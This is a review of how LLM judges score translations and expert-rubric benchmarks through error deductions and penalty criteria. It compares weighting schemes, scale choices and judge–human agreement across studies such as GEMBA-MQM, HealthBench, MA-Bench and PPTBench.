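|---|---|---|
| First ESA group | .227 | .170 |
| Second ESA group | .250 | .236 |
| New MQM group | – | .189 |

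In both ESA groups, the same people marked the errors and chose the scores, so the two columns differ only in whether the score was chosen or calculated from the marked errors. The chosen scores agreed better with the reference than the calculated ones did, even though the reference scores were also calculated from marked errors. However, the gap is small in the second group, and all the correlations are low.

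One reason may be that annotators notice more errors than they mark. To check whether annotators were paying attention, the researchers replaced part of some translations with random words. ESA annotators marked the damage in only 56% of cases, but gave the damaged version a lower score in 86%. MQM annotators marked it in 76% of cases, and the score, which is calculated only from marked errors, was lower in 78%. ESA was also faster, at 34 seconds per segment compared with 49 for MQM.

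Kocmi and colleagues then looked for the weights that best reproduced the annotators' scores. The best ratio of major to minor weights was 4.8 to 1, close to the usual 5 to 1. But the annotators had first completed a tutorial with instructions to give 80 to a translation with one minor error, 20 to one with a major mistranslation and 5 to one with a major omission. By these scores, a major error takes off 4 to 4.75 times as many points as a minor one, so the annotators may have been following the tutorial.

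The two MQM evaluations ranked the systems almost alike but gave very different scores. On the same texts, WMT's annotators marked 3.37 errors per segment and deducted 7.1 points on average, while the new group marked only 0.53 errors and deducted 1.2 points. Individual annotators were also inconsistent. When the new MQM group graded the same texts again two months later, only 29% of the errors overlapped with an error from the first round, and 17% also had the same severity.

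### Turning the scheme into a prompt

*GEMBA-MQM* (Kocmi and Federmann, 2023) gives GPT-4 the task of an MQM annotator. The prompt contains the source text, the translation, a list of error categories and definitions of three severity tiers, but no reference translation. It also includes the same three worked examples for every language pair. The scoring deducts 25 points for each critical error, 5 for each major error and 1 for each minor error.

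In the Google study, 25 points was the most a segment could lose. The prompt instead deducts 25 points for each critical error, and a segment can have several.

The definition of a major error also changed. Freitag and colleagues define it as an error that may confuse or mislead the reader, for instance because it changes the meaning significantly. In the GEMBA-MQM prompt, critical errors prevent comprehension, major errors disrupt the flow of a text that is still understandable, and minor errors do neither. If a translator of the museum's notice turns 12 euros into 21, the sentence still reads smoothly and is understandable. The error is major under Freitag and colleagues' definition but minor under a literal reading of the GEMBA-MQM prompt.

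GEMBA-MQM was very good at ranking systems. In preliminary results from WMT's 2023 contest, it came first, with 96.5% of system pairs in the human order. But a simpler prompt may have worked about as well. In an earlier paper, *Large Language Models Are State-of-the-Art Evaluators of Translation Quality* (2023), Kocmi and Federmann had asked GPT models for a score without a list of errors. They later compared the two approaches on WMT data from 2022:

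| System pairs in the human order | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Score calculated from listed errors | 86.5% | 89.4% |
| Direct score, two versions of the prompt | 86.5% and 86.9% | 87.6% and 89.8% |

Listing errors gave no clear advantage in ranking systems, although it does tell a translator what to fix.

Changing the list of categories made a bigger difference. An earlier version of the prompt included "locale convention", a category for errors such as wrong date or currency formats, and GPT-3.5 Turbo put 32% of all errors there. In one case, it objected to the word "Euros" in a correct translation of a Czech sentence about an admission price of 16.50 euros. When Kocmi and Federmann removed the category, about half of these errors disappeared and the rest moved to other categories. Accuracy with GPT-3.5 Turbo fell from 89.8% to 86.5% on the 2022 data but rose from 81.3% to 83.0%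 on the researchers' own Czech and German data.

### A bias towards "major"

In *RUBRIC-MQM*, Kim (2025) tested how well a judge labels errors when it doesn't have to find them. Kim marked passages in Chinese–English translations and asked GPT-4o to classify them using the GEMBA-MQM prompt. In a test set with equal numbers of major and minor errors, the judge called 64% of the passages major and 19% minor. In another set, half of the translations were correct, but the judge labeled none of them error-free. Kim suspects this is because the prompt did not offer "no error" as a severity level. Marking a passage may also have made the judge more likely to label it as an error.

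Kim's remedy, RUBRIC-MQM, replaces the severity tiers with a score from 0 to 100 for each marked passage, and a rubric describes what the scores mean. To compare the two methods, Kim converted the new scores back into tiers, using the cut-off that gave the best match. The share of "major" labels that were right rose from 62% to 76%, but the judge still recognised only 12% of the correct translations.

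Kim also compared the resulting segment scores with scores that people had assigned directly to a set of human translations. The best version of RUBRIC-MQM reached a Pearson correlation of .351, compared with .099 for GEMBA-MQM and .16 for the deductions of human MQM annotators. Kim tried several models and two ways of combining the passage scores, so .351 partly reflects picking the best result. The study also covers only one language pair. Still, the human figure of .16 suggests that deductions are only weakly related to how people rate translations that are already good.

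### Ten judgements per segment

The same judge can also give the same segment very different scores from one run to the next. To address this, Junczys-Dowmunt (2025), in *GEMBA-MQM V2*, grades every segment ten times and combines the results. The judge is GPT-4.1-mini, a smaller and newer model than GPT-4, and it is given the full source document. It lists each error with its severity, type and a short description. Errors are weighted 25, 5 or 1 by severity, except minor punctuation errors, which are weighted 0.1.

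In one example, the judge graded a German translation of the headline "Siso's depictions of land, water center new gallery exhibition". The translator had misread the verb "center" as a noun, which produced a "water centre". The ten runs gave these results:

| Errors listed | Deduction | Number of runs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 major, 1 minor | 6 | 5 |
| 2 major, 1 minor | 11 | 3 |
| 2 critical | 50 | 1 |
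| 2 critical, 1 major | 55 | 1 |

Six of the ten runs listed exactly two errors. The deduction was 6 points in five of them and 50 in the other, entirely because of the severity labels.

To combine the runs, a program first removes any score more than two standard deviations from the mean. Here, the mean deduction is 16.8 and two standard deviations are about 36 points, so the program removes the 55 and just keeps the 50. It then sorts the remaining scores from the smallest deduction to the largest and gives the first a weight of 1, the second 1/2, the third 1/3 and so on:

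combined deduction = (d₁/1 + d₂/2 + … + dₙ/n) / (1/1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n)

For the nine remaining runs, this gives 24.04 / 2.83 = 8.50 points, while their ordinary average is about 12.6. The method gives lenient runs more weight because LLM judges often list errors that aren't there. Junczys-Dowmunt decided against using only the most lenient run, since it might miss a real error that others had found. Averaging also produces fewer ties, because a single run can give only a few different scores.

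GEMBA-MQM V2 had the highest average agreement with human MQM scores among 36 automatic metrics on data from WMT's 2024 contest. Its average was .728, compared with .725 for MetricX-24, a model trained specifically to score translations. Single runs scored between .716 and .723, so combining ten runs added about .01. This helped most consistently when scoring single segments. When ranking systems, the best single run beat the combined score in all three language pairs.

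| Rank of GEMBA-MQM V2, 2024 data | Single segments | Whole systems |
|---|---|---|
| English–German | 1 | 16 |
| English–Spanish | 2 | 4 |
| Japanese–Chinese | 3 | 1 |

The metric scores a whole system by taking a simple average over segments, and Junczys-Dowmunt suggests that the weights may not suit this method. The lack of a 25-point limit per segment could be part of the problem. The highest and lowest scores for one segment sometimes differed by several hundred points, and one such segment can cancel out small differences on many others.

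The results also depended on the exact version of the model. In December 2024, GPT-4o performed as well as GPT-4.1-mini did later. By May 2025, GPT-4o's performance had dropped so far that Junczys-Dowmunt considered it unsuitable, and only returning to an older, fixed version restored the original results.

### Other ways to set the deductions

If a judge can't reliably tell major errors from critical ones, one solution is to deduct the same for both. Hrabal, Glembek and colleagues (2025), in *CUNI and Phrase at WMT25 MT Evaluation Task*, describe AutoLQA, a judge from the translation software company Phrase, which deducts 1 point for a minor error and 5 for a major or critical one. It then divides the total by the number of words in the source text:

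score = 1 − deductions / source words, but never below 0

A 20-word sentence with a wrong price scores 0.75 whether the judge calls the error major or critical. With weights of 25 for critical, 5 for major and 1 for minor errors, a critical error would deduct five times as much as a major one. Hrabal and colleagues compared models rather than weights, so their results do not show whether merging the tiers improved agreement.

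Dividing by length may not match how people score. In the ESA experiment, the scores that annotators chose correlated at −.52 with the number of major errors in a segment, but only at −.37 with that number divided by the segment's length.

Hrabal and colleagues compared AutoLQA, which runs on a version of GPT-4o mini that Phrase fine-tuned, with 14 neural networks that predict a score without listing errors. On one set of human MQM scores, AutoLQA had a Kendall correlation of .279 and the best network had .262. On another set, AutoLQA had .315 and the best network had .324. Combining AutoLQA with one of the networks raised the correlations to .293 and .347, higher than any single system achieved. This suggests that AutoLQA's deductions and the networks' direct predictions contain partly different information.

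*EviSI* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses deductions to evaluate simultaneous interpreting by machines, where good interpreters may shorten a speech as long as they keep its content. Before grading any system, the judge, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, lists the key facts and statements in the original speech and rates the importance of each from 1 to 3. It uses the same list for every system, so it can't treat a fact as vital for one and trivial for another.

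For key facts such as names and quantities, the deduction is 4 × importance × loss. The loss is 0.5 if the interpreter conveys the fact partially, 0.8 if the interpreter omits it and 1 if the interpreter contradicts it. If a museum's ticket price has an importance of 3, the deduction is 12 points for saying 21 euros instead of 12, and 9.6 points for leaving the price out. The formula for statements is the same, but with a factor of 5 instead of 4. The deduction is between 5 and 8 points for an error of logic and between 2 and 6 for an error of fluency. The judge merges reports of the same error, and a program then subtracts the deductions from 100. The score can't fall below zero and isn't adjusted for length.

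Yan and colleagues compared EviSI's scores for six commercial systems with those given by professional interpreters. From English to Chinese, EviSI ranked all 15 pairs of systems as the interpreters did. From Chinese to English, it agreed with them on 11. Its performance varied across the nine collections of speeches, and on one of them its Kendall correlation with the human ranking was −.067, while an older metric, COMET20, reached .733. For single outputs, EviSI was not clearly better than COMETKiwi, a trained metric that needs no reference translation. The study had no separate test set and did not compare EviSI with a judge that scores directly.

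In one English–Chinese collection, EviSI's average score for every system was 9 to 12 points higher than the interpreters' average. In another, it was 3 to 9 points lower for every system, so no single correction could fix both.

### Results from the WMT contests

WMT's 2025 contest tested many judges and trained metrics on the same data. Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues (2025) report in *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* that large language models ranked systems well, but older metrics that use a reference translation did better on single segments. All types of graders still had difficulty finding the exact errors.

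This is almost the reverse of GEMBA-MQM V2's results on the 2024 English–German data, where it ranked first for single segments and sixteenth for systems. In 2025, the segments were longer and much of the human grading used ESA rather than MQM, which could have affected the rankings.

*CompactQE* (Guttmann, Fraś and colleagues, 2026) reports soft pairwise accuracy for three of the language pairs from 2025. This measure scores system rankings and takes into account how certain each ranking is. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached .87 and GEMBA-MQM V2 .84, compared with .73 for COMET22, an older reference-based metric. Two open models with about 30 billion parameters, small enough to run on a company's own hardware, reached .83 and .82. Two human annotators agreed with each other at only .71, but this comparison favours the models because they were compared with the average of two people.

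The models did much worse at locating errors. Gemini 3 Flash, the best of the four models Guttmann and colleagues tested, had an F1 score of 18% for Czech–German, 14% for English–Italian and 8% for English–Ukrainian. Human annotators scored between 30% and 37% when compared with each other. A judge can therefore rank systems well even if most of the errors it marks differ from those a person would mark.

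Some models also listed the same error in several severity tiers or quoted words that weren't in the translation. For Czech–German, a simple filter for both mistakes removed half of the 44,099 errors listed by Qwen3, one of the open models, and 7% of Gemini 3 Flash's. Without such a filter, a deduction formula would count many errors more than once and deduct points for others that don't exist. The system rankings above avoid this problem for Qwen3 because Guttmann and colleagues also asked it for a direct score.

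Some developers have gone back to direct scores. *North Small Translate* (2026), Cohere's report on a translation model, cites the 2025 contest as evidence that strong language models excel at evaluation while trained metrics no longer correlate well with human scores. Cohere therefore had GPT-5.6 Sol score adequacy and fluency separately and averaged the two. The contest supports this choice for comparing systems, but less so for scoring single segments.

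The main task in the 2026 contest was to find errors and label them minor or major. WMT (2026) converted each list of errors into a score by starting at 100 and deducting 10 points per major error and 2.5 per minor one, except that a single major error covering the whole segment gives a score of 0. *Hy-MT3* (2026) lists the contest's findings paper in its references with the subtitle "Compact open models are competitive quality evaluators", which fits the results of Guttmann and colleagues for system rankings.

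The ratio of 4 to 1 is close to the traditional one, but the formula deducts less than people do. When Kocmi and colleagues planted random words in translations, the average ESA score fell by 27 points, from 79.5 to 52.6. The 2026 formula would deduct 10 for one such error. A judge using it would probably give higher scores than a person even if both marked exactly the same errors.

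## Expert-written rubrics with penalty criteria

In the translation schemes, the judge has to find the errors and decide how serious they are. Another common design leaves less to the judge by using a checklist that experts write for each task. Like the museum's checklist, it has positive criteria, which add points, but it also has penalty criteria, which each describe a particular mistake and subtract points. Each criterion is a single yes-or-no statement rather than a broad quality such as fluency.

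### Scores below zero

The usual formula puts only the positive criteria in the denominator:

score = (weights of positive criteria met − penalties for mistakes made) / sum of all positive weights

An answer that meets every positive criterion and makes no listed mistake scores 1, or 100 on a 100-point scale. An empty answer scores 0, and an answer that loses more in penalties than it earns scores below 0.

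The museum reply earned 5 of 10 points on the checklist. If the museum adds a penalty criterion that takes off 6 points for stating a wrong price, the reply scores (5 − 6) / 10, or −10 out of 100. The wrong price lowers the total by 9 checklist points, because the reply fails to earn 3 points and loses another 6. Without the sentence about tickets, the same reply would score 50.

The penalty discourages a chatbot from guessing the price. If the chatbot is right with probability p, stating a price changes its score by 3p − 6(1 − p) points on average, which is a gain only if p is above two thirds. On a checklist without penalties, a guess can never lower the score.

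Some graders allow partial marks. In *An Inspectable LLM Council for Multi-Model Research Answer Aggregation* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026), the judge rates each criterion from 0 to 4, and the rating is multiplied by the criterion's weight. In the paper's example, two positive criteria with weights of 10 and 5 get ratings of 4 and 2, which adds 50 points. A negative criterion with a weight of −10 gets a rating of 3, which subtracts 30. The maximum is 4 × 15 = 60, so the answer scores 20/60, or 33.3 out of 100.

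The effect of a penalty depends on how many positive points the rubric contains. In *MA-Bench*, models write planning briefs for military operations. Positive criteria add 9, 5 or 2 points, and mistakes subtract 5 or 9. The benchmark keeps negative scores because a floor at zero would hide the mistakes that penalties are meant to catch. But the ten rubrics contain 7,196 positive points and only 1,085 penalty points, so a brief that did nothing right and made every listed mistake would score about −15 out of 100. A typical brief contains about four listed mistakes, two of them critical, and loses roughly 4 points on the 100-point scale for them. *MA-Bench* describes the worst tier as mistakes that partial credit must not offset, yet meeting one critically important criterion adds 9 points, the same number that one of these mistakes subtracts.

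Penalties weigh much more in *Beyond Fluency* (Al-Sumaidaee, Abdoli and colleagues, 2026), a test of Saudi dialect. Native speakers write the positive criteria in advance, and human graders add penalties after reading each response. The total penalty has no limit. The lowest score was −44.8%, and 10 of 124 responses scored below zero.

Kimi K3 ranked first with an average of 53.1%, ahead of GPT-5.6 at 52.6%, because of the few responses that scored below zero. If the minimum score were zero, GPT-5.6 would lead by about 55.2% to 54.0%. Al-Sumaidaee and colleagues have not yet published figures on how well their graders agree. These would be especially useful here because a grader who looks harder for mistakes will find more to deduct.

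### HealthBench

The best-known benchmark of this kind is HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025 to test how well chatbots answer health questions. According to *ClinConsensus* (2026), which presents a similar benchmark for Chinese medicine, 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for 5,000 conversations, with a median of 11 per conversation. The physicians also set the weights, which range from −10 to 10. GPT-4.1 is the judge and checks one criterion at a time.

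Penalties make up a substantial part of these rubrics. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) uses HealthBench's criteria to grade Google's AI Overviews, the summaries shown above search results. Of the study's 41,180 criteria, 12,218 (30%) describe content that an answer should avoid. In *MA-Bench*, the share is 12%.

*GAPS* (2025), a rival medical benchmark, objects that HealthBench gives no clear rationale for weighting one criterion above another, so different rubrics may follow different standards. *ClinConsensus* points out that good content can make up for bad, as in a deduction scheme without a cap. If a rubric contains 60 positive points, an answer that earns them all but includes one piece of advice with the maximum 10-point penalty still scores 50/60, or 83%.

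OpenAI checked the judge against physicians on 34 "consensus" criteria that recur across conversations. Physicians gave 60,896 verdicts on whether a response met one of these criteria. The measure of agreement is macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for "met" and "not met". GPT-4.1 reached .709, and *Does the Citation Matter?* obtained .707 when it repeated the check on a sample. *MeditronFO* (2026), a report on medical language models, calculates .672 for the physicians themselves by comparing each one with the others who graded the same response. This fits OpenAI's conclusion, reported in The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*, that the judge agreed with physicians about as well as physicians agreed with one another.

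The check leaves out most of the rubric, though, because only 15% of the criteria in the AI Overviews study were consensus criteria. Physicians wrote the other 85%, each for a single conversation.

There is also evidence that a judge can do well on this check and still give quite different scores from another judge. *MeditronFO* used Gemma-4-31B, an open model from Google, as the judge. Its agreement with the physicians was .698, almost as high as GPT-4.1's. The table compares the scores Gemma gave gpt-oss-120b with those OpenAI published using GPT-4.1 as the judge.

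| Part of HealthBench | Gemma's score minus OpenAI's |
|---|---|
| Full benchmark | +6.9 points |
| Hard conversations | +11.6 points |
| Consensus criteria | −6.4 points |

Some of the difference may come from how the two teams generated the answers. But the change of sign means no single correction can convert one judge's scores into the other's, and *MeditronFO* compares models only when the same judge has graded them.

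Hicks, Trofimov and colleagues (2026) followed with HealthBench Professional, which tests tasks from clinical work. In about a third of the examples, physicians deliberately try to make the model fail. The weights still run from −10 to 10, but the judge is now GPT-5.4. The best-scoring system, a version of ChatGPT for clinicians, outscored human specialists who had unlimited time and web access. It also runs on GPT-5.4, so the judge's scores may be biased in its favour.

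The new version also takes off 1.47 points for every 500 characters beyond the first 2,000, so a 4,000-character answer loses 5.9 points. Deduction schemes tend to penalise long answers, but a longer answer has more chances to gain points when most criteria award them. *MA-Bench* limits briefs to 3,000 words for the same reason. Without the limit, the rank correlation between a model's average brief length and its score rose from .26 to .70.

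Criteria written by experts can still be hard to apply. *Are We Grading Properly?* (2026) used a language model to look for faults in the criteria of HealthBench Professional. The model flagged 29.6% of them for combining several requirements and 65.4% as misaligned or too rigid. The 29.6% figure is only a rough estimate because it depends strongly on which model checks the criteria.

Combining requirements in one criterion distorts the score. If a 10-point criterion requires two facts, an answer with only one of them gets no points, whereas two separate 5-point criteria would give it 5. If a penalty criterion names two mistakes, an answer that makes only one will lose either no points or the full deduction for both, depending on how the judge reads the wording.

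### Newer checks against experts

*PanCanBench* (Zhao, Damle and colleagues, 2026) uses 282 real questions from a helpline for pancreatic cancer patients and their families. For each question, two oncology fellows (physicians training as cancer specialists) independently wrote criteria with positive and negative points. A model merged the two lists, and a third fellow settled the final weights.

Two fellows graded answers to 40 of the questions, with 424 criteria in total, to validate GPT-5 as the judge. GPT-5's average kappa with the fellows was .528, and the fellows' kappa with each other was .518. The F1 scores were .838 for GPT-5 and .855 for the fellows. By these figures, GPT-5 was about as good a grader as a second fellow. However, the figures combine positive and penalty criteria, so GPT-5 could have graded one kind much worse than the other.

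The way Zhao and colleagues prepared the rubrics may also have helped. Whenever two models' scores for the same answers differed by more than 20 points, a third model reworded the criteria. The rewording probably made the criteria clearer for everyone, but it selected for wording that models interpret alike.

The study also shows that penalties written in advance can miss errors. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, described the chemotherapy drug Abraxane as a targeted therapy, the kind of mistake that rubrics often fail to anticipate. OpenAI's o3 had the highest rubric score, 82.3%, but made factual errors more often than the other GPT models. Zhao and colleagues therefore searched for errors separately by splitting each answer into single claims and having two models check them with web search. They counted a claim as false only if both models rejected it. An open-ended deduction scheme can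 include such errors in the score itself if the judge notices them.

Of the studies here, *MA-Bench* publishes the most detailed breakdown. Four experienced military planners each gave 190 verdicts on the same briefs, and a majority agreed on 164. The judge, GPT-5.6, passed the benchmark's entry test with a kappa of .54, compared with .43 for the planners. In a fairer comparison, *MA-Bench* left out each planner in turn and compared that planner and the judge with the majority of the other three. The judge's average kappa fell to .46, and the planners' rose to .52.

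Agreement also depended on the type of criterion:

| Weight of the criterion | Verdicts | Judge's kappa with the expert majority |
|---|---|---|
| +9 | 51 | .49 |
| +5 | 47 | .65 |
| +2 | 24 | .83 |
| −5 | 20 | .37 |
| −9 | 22 | .21 |

The judge agreed with the experts most on the criteria worth the fewest points and least on the mistakes with the largest deductions. The published percentages imply that the judge found more mistakes than the experts did. In 22 verdicts on critical mistakes, the experts found 2, and the judge found both of these and 8 more. In 20 verdicts on lesser mistakes, the experts found 5, and the judge found 4 of these and 5 others. At the benchmark's weights, the experts would have deducted 43 points over these verdicts and the judge 135.

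The numbers are small, and confusing wording may explain part of the gap. A "pass" on a penalty criterion means the brief made the mistake, and in their notes the graders attributed much of the disagreement to this convention. After the study, the researchers corrected thirteen criteria that used the opposite convention.

The output format creates a related risk because the judge lists only the criteria that a brief fails, and the program treats all others as passed. If the judge overlooks a positive criterion, the brief gains points whether or not it meets the criterion, and if the judge overlooks a penalty criterion, the brief loses points whether or not it made the mistake. *MA-Bench* rejects malformed responses for this reason, but a well-formed response can still omit a criterion. Asking the judge for a verdict on every criterion would avoid the problem.

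The penalties in this benchmark are small enough that such mistakes have little effect on the ranking. Weighted scores and a plain count of correct items put the twenty models in nearly the same order, with a Spearman correlation of .99. On a short rubric with large penalties, like the museum's, one wrongly reported mistake could turn a passing score negative.

### When the judge is stricter than people

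A judge may also withhold credit where people would give it. Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, using research plans written by language models. Unlike the other rubrics in this section, theirs use criteria that a model extracted from published papers, ten for each plan. Experts rated 84% of the criteria as at least necessary for a good plan. All criteria count equally, and there are no penalties.

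Three experts graded each of the plans for 100 machine learning research goals, and Goel and colleagues compared their majority verdicts with those of the model judges GPT-5-Thinking, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet. The judges agreed with the experts in 89% to 98% of cases where the experts considered a criterion violated, but in only 22% to 49% of cases where they considered it satisfied. For the plans from the newly trained model, the published rates imply that the experts considered about 84% of the criteria satisfied, while the judges considered between 25% and 40% satisfied.

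The experts and the judges applied slightly different standards. The experts tended to mark a criterion as met if the plan addressed it, even imperfectly. The judges had to mark it as unmet if the relevant part of the plan broke any of seven general guidelines, for example by being vague or needlessly expensive. Telling the judge in its prompt how to treat partial fulfilment might reduce some of the disagreement.

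The effect on a deduction score is large. Suppose a plan starts at 100 and loses 10 points for each of ten criteria that it fails. Claude 4 Sonnet agreed with the experts on 96.2% of violated criteria and 34.1% of satisfied ones in the trained model's plans. If those rates held for every plan, the average scores would be:

| Criteria satisfied, according to experts | Experts' score | Judge's average score |
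|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 34 |
| 8 | 80 | 28 |
| 5 | 50 | 19 |
| 0 | 0 | 4 |

The judge finds nearly every real fault but gives even a perfect plan only 34 points. The best plans lose the most points because they satisfy the most criteria, and the judge wrongly rejects many of these. Like overlooked errors, these rejections compress the scale, but they do so by lowering the high scores. A 30-point difference between two plans shrinks to about 9 points, which random variation can hide more easily. Lowering the pass mark would correct for the average harshness but would not restore the lost differences.

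A strict judge may still be able to tell which of two plans is better. GPT-5-Thinking accepted the fewest criteria of the three judges, but it agreed most often with the expert majority on which plan was better overall, in 75.3% of cases. Goel and colleagues asked for this preference in a separate question rather than calculating it from the criteria.

### Fixing the severity of each defect in advance

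Rubric writers can also fix the severity of an error in advance without predicting where it will occur. *PPTBench* (Wang, Chi and colleagues, 2026) does this for presentation slides. Coding agents receive a picture of a scientific flow diagram and have to rebuild it as an editable slide. The judge, GPT-5.6 Luna, first decides whether the slide preserves the process shown in the diagram and whether it is readable. A slide that fails either test gets 0.

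For slides that pass, the judge looks for visual defects but doesn't assign any points. It picks each defect from a fixed list and estimates what share of the relevant elements it affects. The list gives each type of defect a base deduction of 3, 1.5 or 0.5 points, and a program multiplies this by a factor that grows with the affected share:

| Share affected | Factor |
|---|---|
| Up to 2% | 1 |
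| Over 2%, up to 10% | 1.25 |
| Over 10%, up to 25% | 1.5 |
| Over 25%, up to 50% | 2 |
| Over 50% | 2.5 |

Text that runs outside its box has a base deduction of 3 points, which stays at 3 if the defect affects 2% of the text or less. An unexpected line break has a base deduction of only 1.5 points, but this rises to 3.75 if it affects more than half of the text. A minor defect such as a wrong font size deducts at most 1.25 points, however widespread it is. Total deductions are limited to 30 points for layout, 40 for text and 30 for graphics.

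Using shares also avoids penalizing large diagrams for their size. A fault in four of forty boxes deducts fewer points than the same fault in four of four. Because the list determines the severity, the judge can't call a defect major in one slide and minor in the next, but it can still choose the wrong type of defect or misjudge how far it extends.

Wang and colleagues compared the judge with three human annotators on the pass-or-fail tests for 200 slides. The judge agreed with the annotators' majority verdict in 86.5% of cases, a kappa of about .70. Kappas between pairs of annotators ranged from .65 to .78.

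They did not compare the deductions with human scores. Even the lists of defects would have been an unreliable reference, because all three annotators passed 52 of the slides but listed exactly the same defects on only 9 of them.

The judge's lists of defects vary too. It grades each slide three times, and the program keeps every defect that appears in any round in which the slide passed, along with the largest share reported. This makes the scores lower than a single round would. For 73% of the slides with a reported box-spacing problem, the judge reported it in only one round. Requiring a defect to appear in two rounds would raise the average score of slides that passed by 5.9 points.

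The ranking of the 36 tested configurations would hardly change, with a Kendall's correlation of .975 between the two versions. The ranking is stable mainly because the pass-or-fail tests determine it. Only 32% of the slides passed them, and a configuration's average score correlates at .997 with its pass rate. The stable ranking is therefore weak evidence about whether the deductions match the points a person would take off.

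## Experiments on score ranges and level descriptions

The translation schemes and expert rubrics differ in too many ways for a comparison of their results to show the effect of any single design choice. Controlled experiments isolate that effect by changing one part of the grading instructions while keeping the texts and the judge the same. Most of these experiments concern quality scores rather than deductions. *Same Judgement, Different Scores* (2026) reports that even in work on quality scores, researchers rarely vary the numerical scale on its own.

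### The same answers on three scales

Li and colleagues had twelve graduate students score 150 items three times, on scales of 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100, with about a week or more between sessions. Six models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and the small Mistral 7B, scored the same items. The researchers compared the average human score for each item with the models' average.

| Scale | ICC, absolute agreement | Mean absolute error, share of the scale |
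|---|---|---|
| 0–5 | .853 | 11.1% |
| 0–10 | .805 | 12.2% |
| 0–100 | .840 | 11.5% |

The 0–5 scale performed best, but the average error differed by only about one percentage point between the best and worst scales. The choice of model mattered more. On the 0–5 scale, the ICC with the human average was .816 for GPT-4o and .596 for Mistral.

The low figure for the 0–10 scale may come partly from the human graders. The ICC among the six men fell from .904 on the 0–5 scale to .836 on the 0–10 scale, while among the six women it hardly changed (.933 and .932). The models' agreement with the men fell by .088, and their agreement with the women fell by .026. In groups this small, one or two people who used the 0–10 scale differently could account for much of the gap.

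The items came from six benchmarks, and the best scale was not the same for all of them:

| Benchmark | What the graders rated | 0–5 | 0–10 | 0–100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STS-B | Similarity of two sentences | .905 | .878 | .928 |
| MoralChoice | Moral decisions | .891 | .843 | .857 |
| ToxiGen | Toxicity | .862 | .832 | .834 |
| SummEval | News summaries | .582 | .463 | .567 |
| TruthfulQA | Truthfulness of answers | .565 | .404 | .476 |
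| MT-Bench | Chat answers | .517 | .570 | .470 |

Agreement was much lower on the last three benchmarks whichever scale the graders used. Similar quality among the texts may explain some of this, since MT-Bench had the lowest ICC on the 0–5 scale but also the smallest average error, 8.5% of the scale. But the models also disagreed with each other. On the 0–5 scale, the reliability of their average score was .573 for summaries, compared with .930 for the average human score on the same texts.

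A change of scale wouldn't fix the worst disagreements. One summary of a football report misidentified the manager who had torn his trousers. People gave it 1.69 out of 5 on average, and the models gave it 4.10.

All graders in the study could use fractions, so someone who wanted to give 74 out of 100 could give 3.7 out of 5. The experiment therefore compares ranges of numbers rather than coarse and fine scales. Each benchmark supplied only 25 items, and the paper gives no confidence intervals for the differences, so the best scale for any one task is uncertain. MT-Bench was the only benchmark whose instructions attached words to bands of scores, from "poor" to "excellent", which may have contributed to its different result. None of the graders listed errors or deducted points.

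The scale can also shift scores up or down. Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, tested ten reasoning models. When the models rated the sentiment and toxicity of sentences, changing the scale alone moved the measured bias by up to 0.93 points. When they marked answers as right or wrong in a second task, detailed prompts made them 28.9 percentage points less lenient, although accuracy rarely changed much.

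### Coarse and fine scales

An LLM judge may not be able to use every point on a whole-number scale reliably. *Conversation-as-Data RAG* (2026) cites a result from ELITR-Bench, where GPT-4 scored answers to questions about meetings on a ten-point scale. When the researchers compared its scores with human scores, they could distinguish only three groups, roughly 1–2, 3–5 and 6–10, so an answer scored 9 was not reliably better than one scored 7.

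Deng, Farber and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading*, had Qwen 2.5 72B grade short answers to science questions with two, three or five labels. Its accuracy fell from 76% with two labels to 57% with five. Some drop is expected because more labels leave more ways to be wrong, but kappa also fell, from .51 to .34. However, the five labels include "contradictory" and "irrelevant", which are different kinds of fault rather than steps on a scale. The paper also doesn't report how well human graders agree with each other on each set of labels, so grading with five labels may be harder for humans too.

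*Evaluating Generative AI for CS1 Code Grading* (Memon and Mohamed, 2025) compared 10-point and 100-point rubrics. GPT-4 graded short Java programs that another model had written to imitate beginners' work. It either applied the rubric directly or used a deduction method, in which it fixed the program, classified each fix as minor or major, and subtracted points from full marks. The table gives average scores out of 10, with the 100-point scores divided by ten.

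| Grader | Poor programs | Moderate programs | Good programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human teaching assistants | 2.27 | 5.68 | 7.83 |
| Direct, 10 points | 3.20 | 6.12 | 7.54 |
| Direct, 100 points | 3.94 | 6.21 | 7.81 |
| Fix and deduct, 10 points | 4.25 | 6.73 | 8.99 |
| Fix and deduct, 100 points | 5.74 | 7.37 | 9.05 |

Memon and Mohamed conclude that the 100-point rubric brought GPT-4's scores closer to the teaching assistants' scores. But in their averages, GPT-4's scores moved further away in five of the six comparisons, and only the direct scores for good programs moved closer. The paper doesn't report the differences for individual programs or the number of programs tested.

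The deduction method gave scores that were too high everywhere, most of all for poor programs, which it overrated by 2.0 points on the 10-point rubric and 3.5 points on the 100-point rubric. A judge that deducts too little for each error would be expected to produce this pattern.

### Order, labels and direction

Many grading prompts list the levels from 1 to 5 with a description of each. In *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Dou and colleagues (2025) kept the descriptions but changed the order of the levels or replaced the numbers with letters or Roman numerals. The table shows the effect on two of their five judges for the 2,780 answers in BiGGen Bench, which includes human scores. The correlations are Spearman's.

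| Change to the list | GPT-4o: scores changed | GPT-4o: correlation with humans | Qwen3-8B: scores changed | Qwen3-8B: correlation with humans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | .567 | – | .509 |
| From 5 down to 1 | 23.6% | .584 | 46.2% | .522 |
| Random order | 22.6% | .595 | 34.9% | .483 |
| Letters, E to A | 18.2% | .563 | 30.5% | .484 |
| Roman numerals | 16.5% | .575 | 33.0% | .481 |

Listing the levels from 5 down to 1 changed nearly half the scores from Qwen3-8B, a small model, but its correlation with human scores rose slightly. The average shift was about half a point, so most of the changed scores must have moved by a single level. Reordering the levels can therefore change many individual scores without making the judge noticeably better or worse overall.

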